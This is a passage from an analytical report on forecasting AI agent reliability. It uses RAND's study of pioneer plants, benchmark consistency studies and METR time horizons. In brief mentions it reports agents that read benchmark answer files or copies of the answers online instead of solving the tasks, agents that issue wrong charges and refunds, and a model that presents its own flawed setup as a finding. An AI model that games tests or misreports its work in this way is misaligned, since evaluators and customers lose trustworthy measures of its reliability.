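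Official records show an even worse result for 2016. EPA (2018) reported that new producers made 1.06 million gallons of liquid cellulosic fuel, against a projected range of 0 to 76 million. These producers included POET-DSM, Abengoa, DuPont and INEOS, whose American plants had a combined capacity of about 88 million gallons, so these four companies produced at most about 1.2% of what their plants could make.

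Output improved in 2017. The US Energy Information Administration's *EPA finalizes Renewable Fuel Standard for 2019, reflecting cellulosic biofuel shortfalls* (2018) put consumption of cellulosic ethanol at about 10 million gallons, half of it made in the United States. Even if DuPont and POET-DSM had made all of the domestic half, they would have reached only about 9% of capacity. The official total for all cellulosic fuel in 2017 was much higher, at 252 million gallons, but according to the Alternative Fuels Data Center's *RFS2 Mandates and Net RINs Generated for Cellulosic Biofuels*, such totals consist mostly of renewable natural gas.

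These figures are close to the equation's 5%, but they include commercial losses, which RAND excluded. Annual fuel totals do not distinguish between a plant that cannot run and one that its owner has shut to save money. A plant waiting for a new owner may also produce nothing, even if its technology is good. Retka Schill and Bailey (2017), in *Inside the Cellulosic Industry*, reported that new companies had taken over the projects at Hugoton, Kansas, formerly Abengoa's, and at Vero Beach, Florida.

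There is also good evidence of technical trouble. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, found that most pioneer cellulosic plants worldwide never reached design capacity. POET-DSM's plant took four years to start up, according to Green Car Congress' *POET Outlines Lessons from 4-Year Long Startup of Project Liberty* (2019). The plants in RAND's study had planned for an average of three and a half months.

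Economic conditions were also poor. EIA listed difficulty getting finance and competition from cheap natural gas, along with problems scaling up. Brown (2019) argued in *Why the cellulosic biofuels mandate fell short* that markets and policy had made it hard for pioneer plants to compete on cost. None of these sources separates the output lost to technical causes from the output lost to commercial ones.

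The best-known measure of the industry's failure is the gap between production and the government's target, but that gap is poor evidence of how the plants ran. The original target for 2015 was 3 billion gallons, and companies had built only 2% of the capacity needed to meet it, so unbuilt plants accounted for nearly all of the shortfall.

A comparison within the industry modestly supports RAND's explanation. Quad County Corn Processors, a small producer, makes ethanol from corn kernel fibre, which is a simpler process than making it from stalks. EPA grouped it with a Canadian company that makes heating oil from wood waste, and in 2016 the two produced roughly 40% of their combined capacity, compared with roughly 1% for the larger new plants. The comparison is partly circular, though, because EPA had put the two in a separate group for already producing consistently.

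EPA eventually found a simpler way to forecast. It estimated the most that new producers could plausibly make, then checked what share of that maximum earlier newcomers had achieved. The shares for 2016, 2017 and 2018 were 1%, 27% and 9%, so EPA projected 12% of the maximum for 2019. This method works without a theory about new steps, but it requires several years of disappointing results from similar plants.

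### Weapons built with immature technology

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has long compared weapons programmes by the maturity of their technology. In 2007, GAO reported that costs had risen by 32.3% in programmes that began development with immature technologies and by 2.6% in those that began with mature ones. Only 16% of the systems had fully mature technologies when development started.

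The twelvefold difference in cost growth fits RAND's general explanation, but it concerns cost rather than performance. Programmes that rely on immature technology may also be more ambitious in other ways, and the GAO's simple comparison of two groups does not separate those effects. The agreement is not very surprising, because RAND had borrowed the idea from earlier research on weapons.

GAO's definition of maturity is looser than RAND's rule about commercial use, because it uses a technology readiness scale on which a working prototype counts toward maturity. The GAO comparison therefore suggests that evidence gathered before full use can help separate risky projects from safer ones, even if it cannot replace experience in service.

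The warnings have had limited effect. Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) reports GAO's finding that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered a fast-track route between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. In its 2026 assessment, GAO still recommended that such programmes start with mature technologies or have a plan to develop immature ones.

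### Which findings survived

The later evidence supports the direction of RAND's main findings much better than their size.

| 1981 finding | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Each new step lowers output | Confirmed | Smaller, especially for liquids and gases |
| Solids plants produce less | Confirmed | Depends on the number of new steps and how mixed the solids are |
| Unknown balances lower output | Supported by RAND's 1986 study | No later estimate |
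| Difficulty with waste lowers output | Supported for solids plants | No later estimate |
| New integrations make no difference | Contradicted by IPA | About 5 points each, with a wide margin of error |
| The equation explains 90% of the variation | Not applicable | Never tested on new plants, and probably too high |

Most of this support comes from Merrow or his firm, and the independent evidence from ethanol and weapons is too crude to test individual coefficients. The case for counting new steps is still fairly strong, because the effect was large in 1981 and appeared again, though smaller, in a much bigger sample. For AI agents, it would be reasonable to start by counting untried steps and new integrations separately. The weight for each would have to come from agents' deployment records, since even among chemical plants the loss per new step varied at least threefold depending on the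 material.

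## How demonstrations overstate reliability

Part of a reliability gap can appear even if an agent is given the same tasks in deployment as in its demonstration, because the demonstration overstated the agent's reliability. The developer may have shown the best of several attempts, tuned the agent on the test tasks, run too few trials, or graded more leniently than a user would.

A forecaster should correct for these problems before counting untried steps. Otherwise, fitting an equation like RAND's to agents' records would attribute losses caused by the test to those steps. RAND did not have this problem in the same form, because design capacity was a planning figure, not a test result.

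### Showing the best of several attempts

Suppose an agent succeeds on each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent. Over *k* attempts:

- probability that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ
- probability that all of them succeed = *p*ᵏ

Researchers use pass@k for the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts, and pass^k for the chance that it succeeds every time. If an agent has 80% reliability and its attempts are independent, pass@5 is over 99.9% and pass^5 is about 33%. A developer can truthfully report the first figure, but a customer who gives the agent one task each working day has only a 33% chance of a week without a failure.

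A video of one successful run is even weaker evidence if nobody knows how many takes it needed. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five takes, so the video hardly distinguishes it from an agent that succeeds 80% of the time.

Both formulas assume that every task is equally hard for the agent. If difficulty varies, the two probabilities move closer together, because the agent keeps succeeding on the easy tasks and failing on the hard ones. Each agent in this table has an average reliability of 80%.

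| Reliability on different tasks | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | Over 99.9% | 33% |
| 98% on half the tasks, 62% on the rest | 99.6% | 50% |
| 100% on four-fifths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 80% | 80% |

A forecaster cannot calculate an agent's single-attempt success rate from its best-of-five score without knowing how the successes were distributed across tasks. Asking the developer for the results of every attempt is much simpler.

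Reporting the best of several attempts is fair if the customer can also try several times and tell which attempt succeeded. A software team can generate five bug fixes, run its tests on each and keep one that passes. A company cannot do the same with an agent that pays refunds, because each attempt could send money.

Agents may not be good at recognising their own successes. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results from the original code and data. The agents succeeded on 93% of runs, but their average stated confidence was 32%. None did better than chance at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. If such an agent made five attempts and had to choose one, it would probably succeed little more often than with a single attempt.

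### How consistent agents are

Rabanser and colleagues first released their study in February 2026 and later updated it with newer models. Much of it relies on repeated runs of the same task. They ran each of 15 models five times per task on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files, and τ-bench simulates customer service. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

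The researchers also reworded each instruction five ways, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and changed the format of the data. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, and they used another language model to look for broken rules. This gave them twelve measures in four groups.

| Dimension | Measures | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions and the same cost | Outcomes varied between runs. Agents chose similar actions each time but often in a different order |
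| Robustness | How much success remains when tools fail, data formats change or instructions are reworded | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but rewording still harmed many |
| Predictability | Calibration (whether 80% confidence means 80% success), discrimination (whether successes get higher confidence than failures) and the Brier score, which reflects both | Calibration improved in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
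| Safety | Share of tasks with no broken rule, and the severity of any violations | Recent models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety separate because an average could hide a rare disaster.

For outcome consistency, they calculate (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is now the share of runs that succeeded, and average the results. An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds on every run or fails on every run, and 0.36 if it succeeds on four runs out of five.

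Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the results. As of late November 2026, the newest models it covered were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All of them succeeded noticeably more often than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. A tracker update also corrected the consistency formula. The old formula gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results, even if the agent succeeded four times in five, so the early scores made agents look less consistent than they were.

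Reliability lags behind success rates in the tracker's scores, but the comparison depends partly on how the researchers built the reliability index. Robustness makes up a third of the index and is already between 0.84 and 0.99 for all 15 agents, so that third has little room to improve. Agents with higher success rates also tend to score higher on the index (the published figures imply a correlation of about 0.92), but the index rises only from 0.69 for the agent with the lowest success rate (17%) to 0.85 for the one with the highest (80%).

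Outcome consistency, by contrast, is highest for the agents with the highest and lowest success rates. The four most successful agents score between 0.81 and 0.87, and the agent that succeeds on only 17% of tasks scores 0.80 because it fails so consistently. The ten agents in between score from 0.55 to 0.73.

This helps to explain why the CORE-Bench study seems to disagree with the Princeton one. Nadgir and colleagues ran five extra trials with each of five agents and found that the more accurate agents were also more consistent. But when accuracy is near 100%, high consistency is largely a matter of arithmetic. If an agent's average success rate is *A*, its outcome consistency by the Princeton formula is at least (2*A* − 1)². The minimum is 0.74 at 93% success and 0.96 at 99%, whereas an agent with 50% success can score anything from 0 to 1. The CORE-Bench sample was also narrow, since all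 five agents used OpenAI models in the same software.

Repeated runs are therefore most informative for agents with intermediate success rates. Even then, they show how failures are spread across tasks but do not change the single-attempt rate.

### Tuning the agent on the test tasks

Developers normally watch an agent fail, change its instructions or tools, and test it again. Some of these changes help with all work of that kind, but others help only with the tasks in the test, so the score rises more than reliability does.

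An agent may also find a benchmark's answers instead of working them out. A Princeton University team discovered that its GAIA agents could open a folder that held the correct answers. The names of other files revealed the benchmark, and in many cases an agent went straight to a website that hosted a copy of the answers. The team removed the clues and blocked the common websites. Nadgir and colleagues found shortcuts in 20 tasks in the original hard version of CORE-Bench, such as a saved result that an agent could read without reproducing anything.

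Sometimes the model has already seen the tasks during training, a problem known as contamination. According to the software company Tessl, OpenAI said in February 2026 that contamination and flawed tests made SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of software repair tasks, less useful for measuring frontier models.

Even without leaks, choosing the highest-scoring version of an agent inflates its score. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions, each with a true reliability of 94%, and tests them on 39 tasks, the number in the corrected CORE-Bench. If the results are independent, there is an 85% chance that at least one version gets a perfect score. The developer will release that version, though it is no more reliable than the other 19.

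The remedy is to test the chosen version on fresh tasks. Nadgir and colleagues did something close to this with 19 additional tasks, mostly from physics, engineering and economics. Twelve agent configurations averaged 94% on the corrected benchmark and 91% on the additional tasks. One task out of 19 is worth about five points, so chance could account for the drop. The researchers had also removed five flawed tasks after examining agents' failures, which may have raised the score on the additional tasks. These tasks had the same structure as the old ones, so a good result on them does not rule out tuning to that structure.

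Changing the scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, can matter far more than changing the tasks. With the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the corrected CORE-Bench tasks in one scaffold, Codex CLI, and 51% in another, CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent, so that scaffold alone does not explain GPT-5.4's lower score. A company that buys access to a model and writes its own scaffold should not expect the score the model got in someone else's.

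Private tasks can prevent leaks, but the results are hard to compare with public scores. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses code licensed from real companies and not available on the public internet. The best agent, which used Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded on 38.8% of runs. Public scores are higher, but it is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from the absence of leaks, because the private tasks may also be harder.

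### Too few trials

Demonstrations overstate reliability because people choose which results to publish. A small test does not overstate reliability on average, since lucky and unlucky results balance out. But an agent with 80% reliability has an 11% chance of completing ten tasks out of ten. If ten companies each test such an agent on ten tasks, there is a 68% chance that at least one of them can announce a perfect result.

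An agent can succeed in every trial of a demonstration and still have a substantial failure rate. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% standard, is the one that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*n* (the "rule of three"). Twenty successes in twenty trials are therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as about 15%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 trials without a failure. One agent's perfect score on the 39 CORE-Bench tasks is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 8%.

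Showing that serious failures are rare takes a great deal of testing. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as American drivers, who had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Even if the cars never had a fatal crash, they would have to drive 275 million miles. A fleet of a hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take roughly 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

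The same calculation applies to an agent that might delete a customer's records. To show that this happens less than once in 10,000 tasks, a developer needs 30,000 tasks without a deletion. This is much easier for software than for cars, because a developer can run thousands of simulated tasks at once. However, the result then holds only for conditions like those in the simulation. If experts have to grade every task, 30,000 is more than most companies can manage.

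Repeating tasks does not make up for testing only a few. Specific Labs ran each agent configuration 80 times, but on only ten tasks. Eight runs of one task give a good idea of how well an agent does on that task, but not how well it would do on an eleventh. If tasks differ greatly in difficulty, the precision of the result is closer to that of a ten-task test than an 80-task one.

### Grading more leniently than a user would

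The best evidence on grading comes from software, because the same work can be graded both by automated tests and by the people who maintain the program. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has compared the two kinds of grading twice.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large public software projects. The original programmers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent's work passed the programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to use. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing submission.

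Even with none out of 15 accepted, the agent's true acceptance rate could have been as high as 20%, by the rule of three. Both projects also had unusually strict standards, and the reviewers were not the projects' own maintainers.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the study of 296 AI-written code changes that *DEMM-Bench* cites, dealt with the last problem. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed changes for 95 tasks without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so an agent with 34% acceptance would score 50%.

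The well-known 24-point difference between automated tests and maintainers includes this adjustment. Without it, the difference is 35 points. The adjusted figure is better for comparing agents with human programmers. But if reliability means success to the user's standard, the raw figure is closer to what a user would experience, even though some of it comes from disagreement among reviewers.

Some of the rejected changes had poor style, while others did not fix the problem or broke another part of the program. METR did not conclude that agents were incapable of acceptable work. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The maintainers worked without the automated checks they normally use.

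Automated grading can also be too strict. OpenAI has pointed out that programmers write tests to check one particular change, so a different solution that also works may fail them. METR checked changes that had failed the automated tests and found wrongly rejected work on only one of 27 tasks. In that sample, at least, excessive strictness was a much smaller problem than leniency.

The newest model in METR's 2026 study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR does not appear to have repeated the study with late-2026 models. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a partial substitute. More than 20 developers wrote its tasks and grading criteria, based on projects they maintain. An attempt scores zero if it fails any essential criterion, and otherwise earns a weighted share of the points. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%.

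These scores are not acceptance rates. Since no attempt can score more than 100%, at least 45.5% of the attempts by Opus 5.5 must have met every essential criterion. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, did not report how the same attempts would have done on ordinary tests alone. The results show that the best models still often fall short of a maintainer's standard, but they do not show whether the gap METR measured has narrowed.

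Partial credit is another form of leniency. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average, yet Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. The all-of-*k* formula applies here too. If a task has ten criteria and an agent meets each one independently 65% of the time, it meets all ten only 1.3% of the time.

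A hurried grader can easily miss the kind of mistake these models made. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

Epoch's result is somewhat harsher than its staff's real experience because the staff had removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually did acceptably on the first try. The models therefore got no credit for work they had already taken over. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later test of six models, including the two in its title, in which none met the standard for employees.

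### The robot on the Mercedes-Benz line

In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest model for controlling robots. The company reported that a humanoid robot running its models had achieved 96% success on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot, Apptronik's Apollo 2, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them.

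The robot worked in real factories, so this result is better evidence than a laboratory test. But Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, the length of the test or the pace of the line, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). What the 96% figure means depends heavily on the number of trials.

| Successes | Trials | Plausible range for true reliability |
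|---|---|---|
| 24 | 25 | 80% to 99% |
| 96 | 100 | 90% to 98% |
| 960 | 1,000 | 95% to 97% |

A buyer would also need to know what counted as a success. Suppose each container holds ten brackets and errors are independent. If the 96% refers to single brackets, the robot fills only 66% of containers correctly, but if it refers to whole containers, the robot places 99.6% of brackets correctly. The buyer would also want to know whether a dropped bracket counted as a failure if the robot picked it up again, and whether the robot kept pace with the line, since a correctly filled container that arrives late can still hold up production.

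宋 (2026) reports in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said a few weeks of additional training for this job had markedly improved the model's performance. That is reasonable preparation if the robot will keep handling the same brackets, but a factory with different parts should expect to need similar training before it sees similar results. Cardenas also said that performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real production line, but 宋 doesn't report the size of the fall, which is the figure a buyer most needs.

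## Untried steps and the length of the task

After correcting an agent's test score for retries, tuning, luck and lenient grading, a forecaster can look at how much of the job is new to agents. For chemical plants, the number of new steps was the strongest direct measure of novelty, and each new step reduced output by almost ten points in the 1981 equation. To use the same predictor for agents, a forecaster has to define a step.

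### Counting an agent's new steps

For an agent, the closest equivalent of a step in a plant is a functional stage. This is a part of the job, such as finding the customer's order, with one result that a person could check separately. A stage is new if no comparable agent has handled it in deployment, regardless of test results.

Stages are a better unit to count than individual tool calls. An agent might find one order with a single database query and need six queries for the next because the customer misspelled a name, but both lookups are the same stage. Counting calls would also make an agent look more novel just because it retries more often.

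Suppose a shop wants an agent to handle warranty claims for washing machines. The job might have these ten stages, each with an invented history.

| Stage | Handled by a comparable agent in deployment? |
|---|---|
| 1. Read the customer's message | Yes |
| 2. Confirm the customer's identity | Yes |
| 3. Find the order | Yes |
| 4. Check the manufacturer's warranty terms | Yes |
| 5. Judge from photographs whether the warranty covers the damage | No |
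| 6. Work out which part has failed | No |
| 7. Check whether the part is in stock | Yes |
| 8. Book a visit in the repair contractor's system | No |
| 9. Refund any delivery charge | Yes |
| 10. Write to the customer and close the case | Yes |

This job has three new steps and may also have a new integration. Perhaps shops' agents already find orders and manufacturers' agents already check warranties, but no agent has done the two in sequence. If the shop's product codes don't match the manufacturer's, nobody would have found out from the earlier deployments.

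The count depends on judgement, as it did for the distillation column in the ethanol plant. Another analyst might treat stages 5 and 6 as a single diagnosis and count two new steps. Two people should therefore agree on what "comparable" means, then count separately before they see any results. They could reasonably call an earlier case comparable if the agent had similar inputs and powers to act, and nobody routinely redid its work.

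A change of model is harder to classify. If a new model made every stage new, the count of new stages would equal the total number of stages, so it is more useful to judge novelty by the stage itself and record the change of model separately.

### Multiplying the stages together

If a job succeeds only when every stage succeeds, and the stages fail independently, the reliability of the whole job is the product of the reliabilities of its stages:

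reliability = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

If a task has ten stages that each work 98% of the time, its overall success rate is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. If three of those stages are new and each works only 90% of the time, the rate falls to 0.98⁷ × 0.90³, or 63%.

Both rates are invented, but they illustrate how new steps could create a reliability gap. The developer of the warranty agent may have used clear photographs and a dummy booking system, so that each of the ten stages worked 98% of the time in the demonstration. The gap would then be 19 percentage points, and the agent would fail twice as often in deployment. If the new stages had been just as unreliable in the demonstration as in deployment, they would have lowered the agent's score without adding to the gap.

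The total number of steps hardly mattered for chemical plants, but an agent that completes each proven stage 98% of the time fails on about 18% of ten-stage jobs even when none of the stages is new. A forecast for an agent therefore needs both the total number of stages and the number of new ones.

### Repairs and shared failures

The product rule assumes that an error at any stage ruins the job, but agents can sometimes notice and repair their errors. If the warranty agent repaired half of its errors at every stage, its proven stages would succeed 99% of the time and its new ones 95%. It would then complete 80% of jobs instead of 63%.

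Some evidence suggests that agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) read samples of failed runs by an early GPT-4 agent and a later agent. The later agent was much more likely to adapt after a mistake instead of repeating the failed action. However, agents still struggled where they got no clear feedback. The warranty agent would probably notice if the booking system rejected a date, but it might never learn that it had misread a photograph. Some errors, such as a refund to the wrong person, are also hard to reverse.

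The rule also assumes that stages fail independently, which is doubtful because one model usually performs every stage. A blurred photograph, for example, could cause errors at both stage 5 and stage 6. More jobs succeed when failures tend to fall on the same jobs than when they fall on different ones. A forecaster who doesn't know how the failures overlap can still calculate upper and lower limits on the success rate.

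| Assumption about the warranty agent | Jobs completed |
|---|---|
| No two stages ever fail on the same job | 56% |
| Stages fail independently | 63% |
| Stages fail independently, and the agent repairs half of its errors | 80% |
| All failures fall on the same tenth of jobs | 90% |

If three stages each fail 10% of the time and seven each fail 2%, the reliability of the whole chain could be anywhere from 56% to 90%. The lower figure is 100% minus the sum of all the failure rates. The upper figure is the reliability of the weakest stage, which the chain can't exceed unless the agent repairs errors. Because the range is so wide, the product rule is better for comparing two designs than for setting a staffing budget.

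### The same steps inside a longer task

A forecaster who multiplies stage reliabilities also assumes that a stage works as well inside a long job as it does when tested alone. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested a version of this assumption on a simple arithmetic task. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 100 problems, each with a starting number and two lists of numbers. At each step, the model had to multiply the previous result by a number from the first list and add a number from the second. Each problem had a short version with 24 steps and a long version that added 24 more steps to the end. Zhao ran each version eight times.

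The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in 573 of 800 runs of the long one. The calculations were the same, so the longer task had made them harder. Zhao also compared 48 steps with 96 using a second model, gpt-oss-20b, and success on the first 48 fell by about 31 percentage points. Some of its long runs gave no readable answer, but counting all of those as correct would still leave a fall of at least 23 points.

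Qwen3-8B had an 87% success rate on the short version. Squaring that rate gives a predicted 76% chance of getting all 48 steps right, but Zhao's published figures imply that the model did so at most 22% of the time.

Most of the increase in errors on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens (short pieces of text). On gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half of the increase. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a separate task, the error rate returned to that of a short task. A developer might get a similar benefit by dividing a long job at points where someone can check the intermediate result.

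The experiments used small models doing arithmetic without tools, so the sizes of the effects may not apply to the agents that companies buy. But they show that a model's score on a whole job can be lower than the product of its scores on the separate stages, even when those scores are high.

### Time horizons

Most agent tests do not report results by stage. METR instead measures a whole task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

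METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each agent six times per task and fits a curve of success against human time on a logarithmic scale. The 50% and 80% horizons are the human times at which the curve crosses those success rates. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so the horizons do not measure how long an agent works.

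A horizon is not directly comparable with the working time of a company's own employees, because the professionals METR times start with little or no knowledge of the project, like a new hire. A job that takes an experienced employee one hour might take a newcomer three, so it could be beyond an agent with a two-hour horizon.

Kwa and colleagues estimated in 2025 that horizons had been doubling about every seven months. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gave a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

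METR added longer tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the work week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 80% horizon is probably about 7 to 10 hours, because Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons to be four to six times shorter. This estimate is based on older models and is not a METR measurement.

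Horizons are also sensitive to errors in the human times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Differences between METR's tasks and real work may matter more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimated METR horizons from models' scores on other benchmarks and compared them with data on work inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The comparison is crude because it combines different kinds of work and different ways of estimating human time. Still, a 2.3-fold error in METR's human times would explain only a small part of a 33-fold difference, so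 task length alone is probably a poor guide to reliability in deployment.

### The constant-hazard model

In survival analysis, the hazard is the chance of failing in the next moment for something that has not failed yet. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's hazard is the same for every minute of human work in a task:

success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

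Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon. The formula is the product rule for a task made of many equal steps. An agent with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 25% chance of completing a four-hour one, because it has to get through two hours of work twice.

The task length for any other success rate *q* is *h* × log₂(1/*q*). The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32*h*, the 90% horizon 0.15*h* and the 99% horizon 0.0145*h*. An agent that completes half of all 40-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 35 minutes.

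Agents are less reliable on longer tasks in both demonstrations and deployment, so length creates a gap only if the deployed tasks are longer. For example, if an agent succeeds on 90% of 20-minute test cases and customers' cases take 40 minutes, the model predicts that it will succeed on 81% of them, a gap of nine points, even if none of the steps is new.

Ord found that the constant-hazard curve fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter. But the published 80% horizons are shorter than a constant hazard predicts from the 50% horizons. Ord gives both horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relays METR's figures for two later models.

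| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant hazard | 80% horizon published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |

The first difference is within the margin of error. The pattern across models is stronger evidence, although METR measured all of them on largely the same tasks and read both horizons from the same fitted curve.

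In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant hazard because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, explains that Hamilton fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

success = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, and appears to fall as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Hamilton's estimates were significantly below 1 for every model and mostly around 0.6. The estimate for people was 0.37, so their success rate falls more slowly than agents' on very long tasks.

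The choice of curve matters most to buyers who need high reliability. The table shows three curves for GPT-5. All of them match its 50% horizon, and the last two also match its 80% horizon.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 44 minutes | 2 minutes | 9% |
| Weibull | 25 minutes | 14 seconds | 20% |
| METR's type of curve (log-logistic) | 25 minutes | 29 seconds | 26% |

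The 99% horizons differ by a factor of eight in this example, but the gap can be much larger. In one comparison based on Hamilton's fits to the full data, the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth of the log-logistic one. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. METR does not publish them because estimating them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

### Why some tasks of the same length always fail

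Zhao proves that a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant hazard, can produce the same kind of curve as Hamilton's, so Hamilton's result does not show that an agent becomes safer as it works through a task. If an agent's 50% horizon is 30 minutes on half of its tasks and eight hours on the rest, its 50% horizon across all of them is about 90 minutes and its 80% horizon about 20 minutes. The ratio is 0.22, close to the published ones, although the hazard is constant within every task. This happens because the long tasks that succeed are more likely to be easy ones. Ord had noted this possibility in 2025.

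Repeated runs show that tasks of similar length differ greatly in how often an agent succeeds at them. METR reports that in six runs of each task of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, only about 3% of the tasks would have had the same result all six times.

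Zhao used METR's repeated runs to estimate the hazard within tasks and found no evidence that it falls. The main analysis suggested that it rises for nine of ten leading models in the newer data. But when Zhao included only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, the result was unclear for all ten. The method also assumes that early steps are equally hard in short and long tasks, which was false in Zhao's own experiments. It is therefore still unknown whether the hazard rises or falls within a real task.

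The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty for AI hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Outside that range, it rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time. Extending an AI system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

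Task length predicts an agent's average success, but not which two-hour tasks it will always fail. Novelty might explain some of the difference between tasks of similar length, as it did between chemical plants of similar size. Other features, such as unclear instructions, might also contribute.

### Evidence on new tools and new combinations

The best test of novelty's effect would compare new and familiar stages in tasks of the same length. METR's time horizons do not provide this comparison, because METR sorts tasks by how long they take humans, not by whether agents have done similar work in deployment. Longer tasks are also likely to contain more new stages, so novelty could explain some of the apparent effect of length.

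In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, most models coped with changed data formats, including altered tool interfaces, for example with a parameter renamed or the fields reordered. A familiar tool with new labels should therefore probably not count as a new step. But the altered tools still did the same things, so the result provides little evidence about how models would handle a tool with a new function, such as a contractor's booking system with its own cancellation rules.

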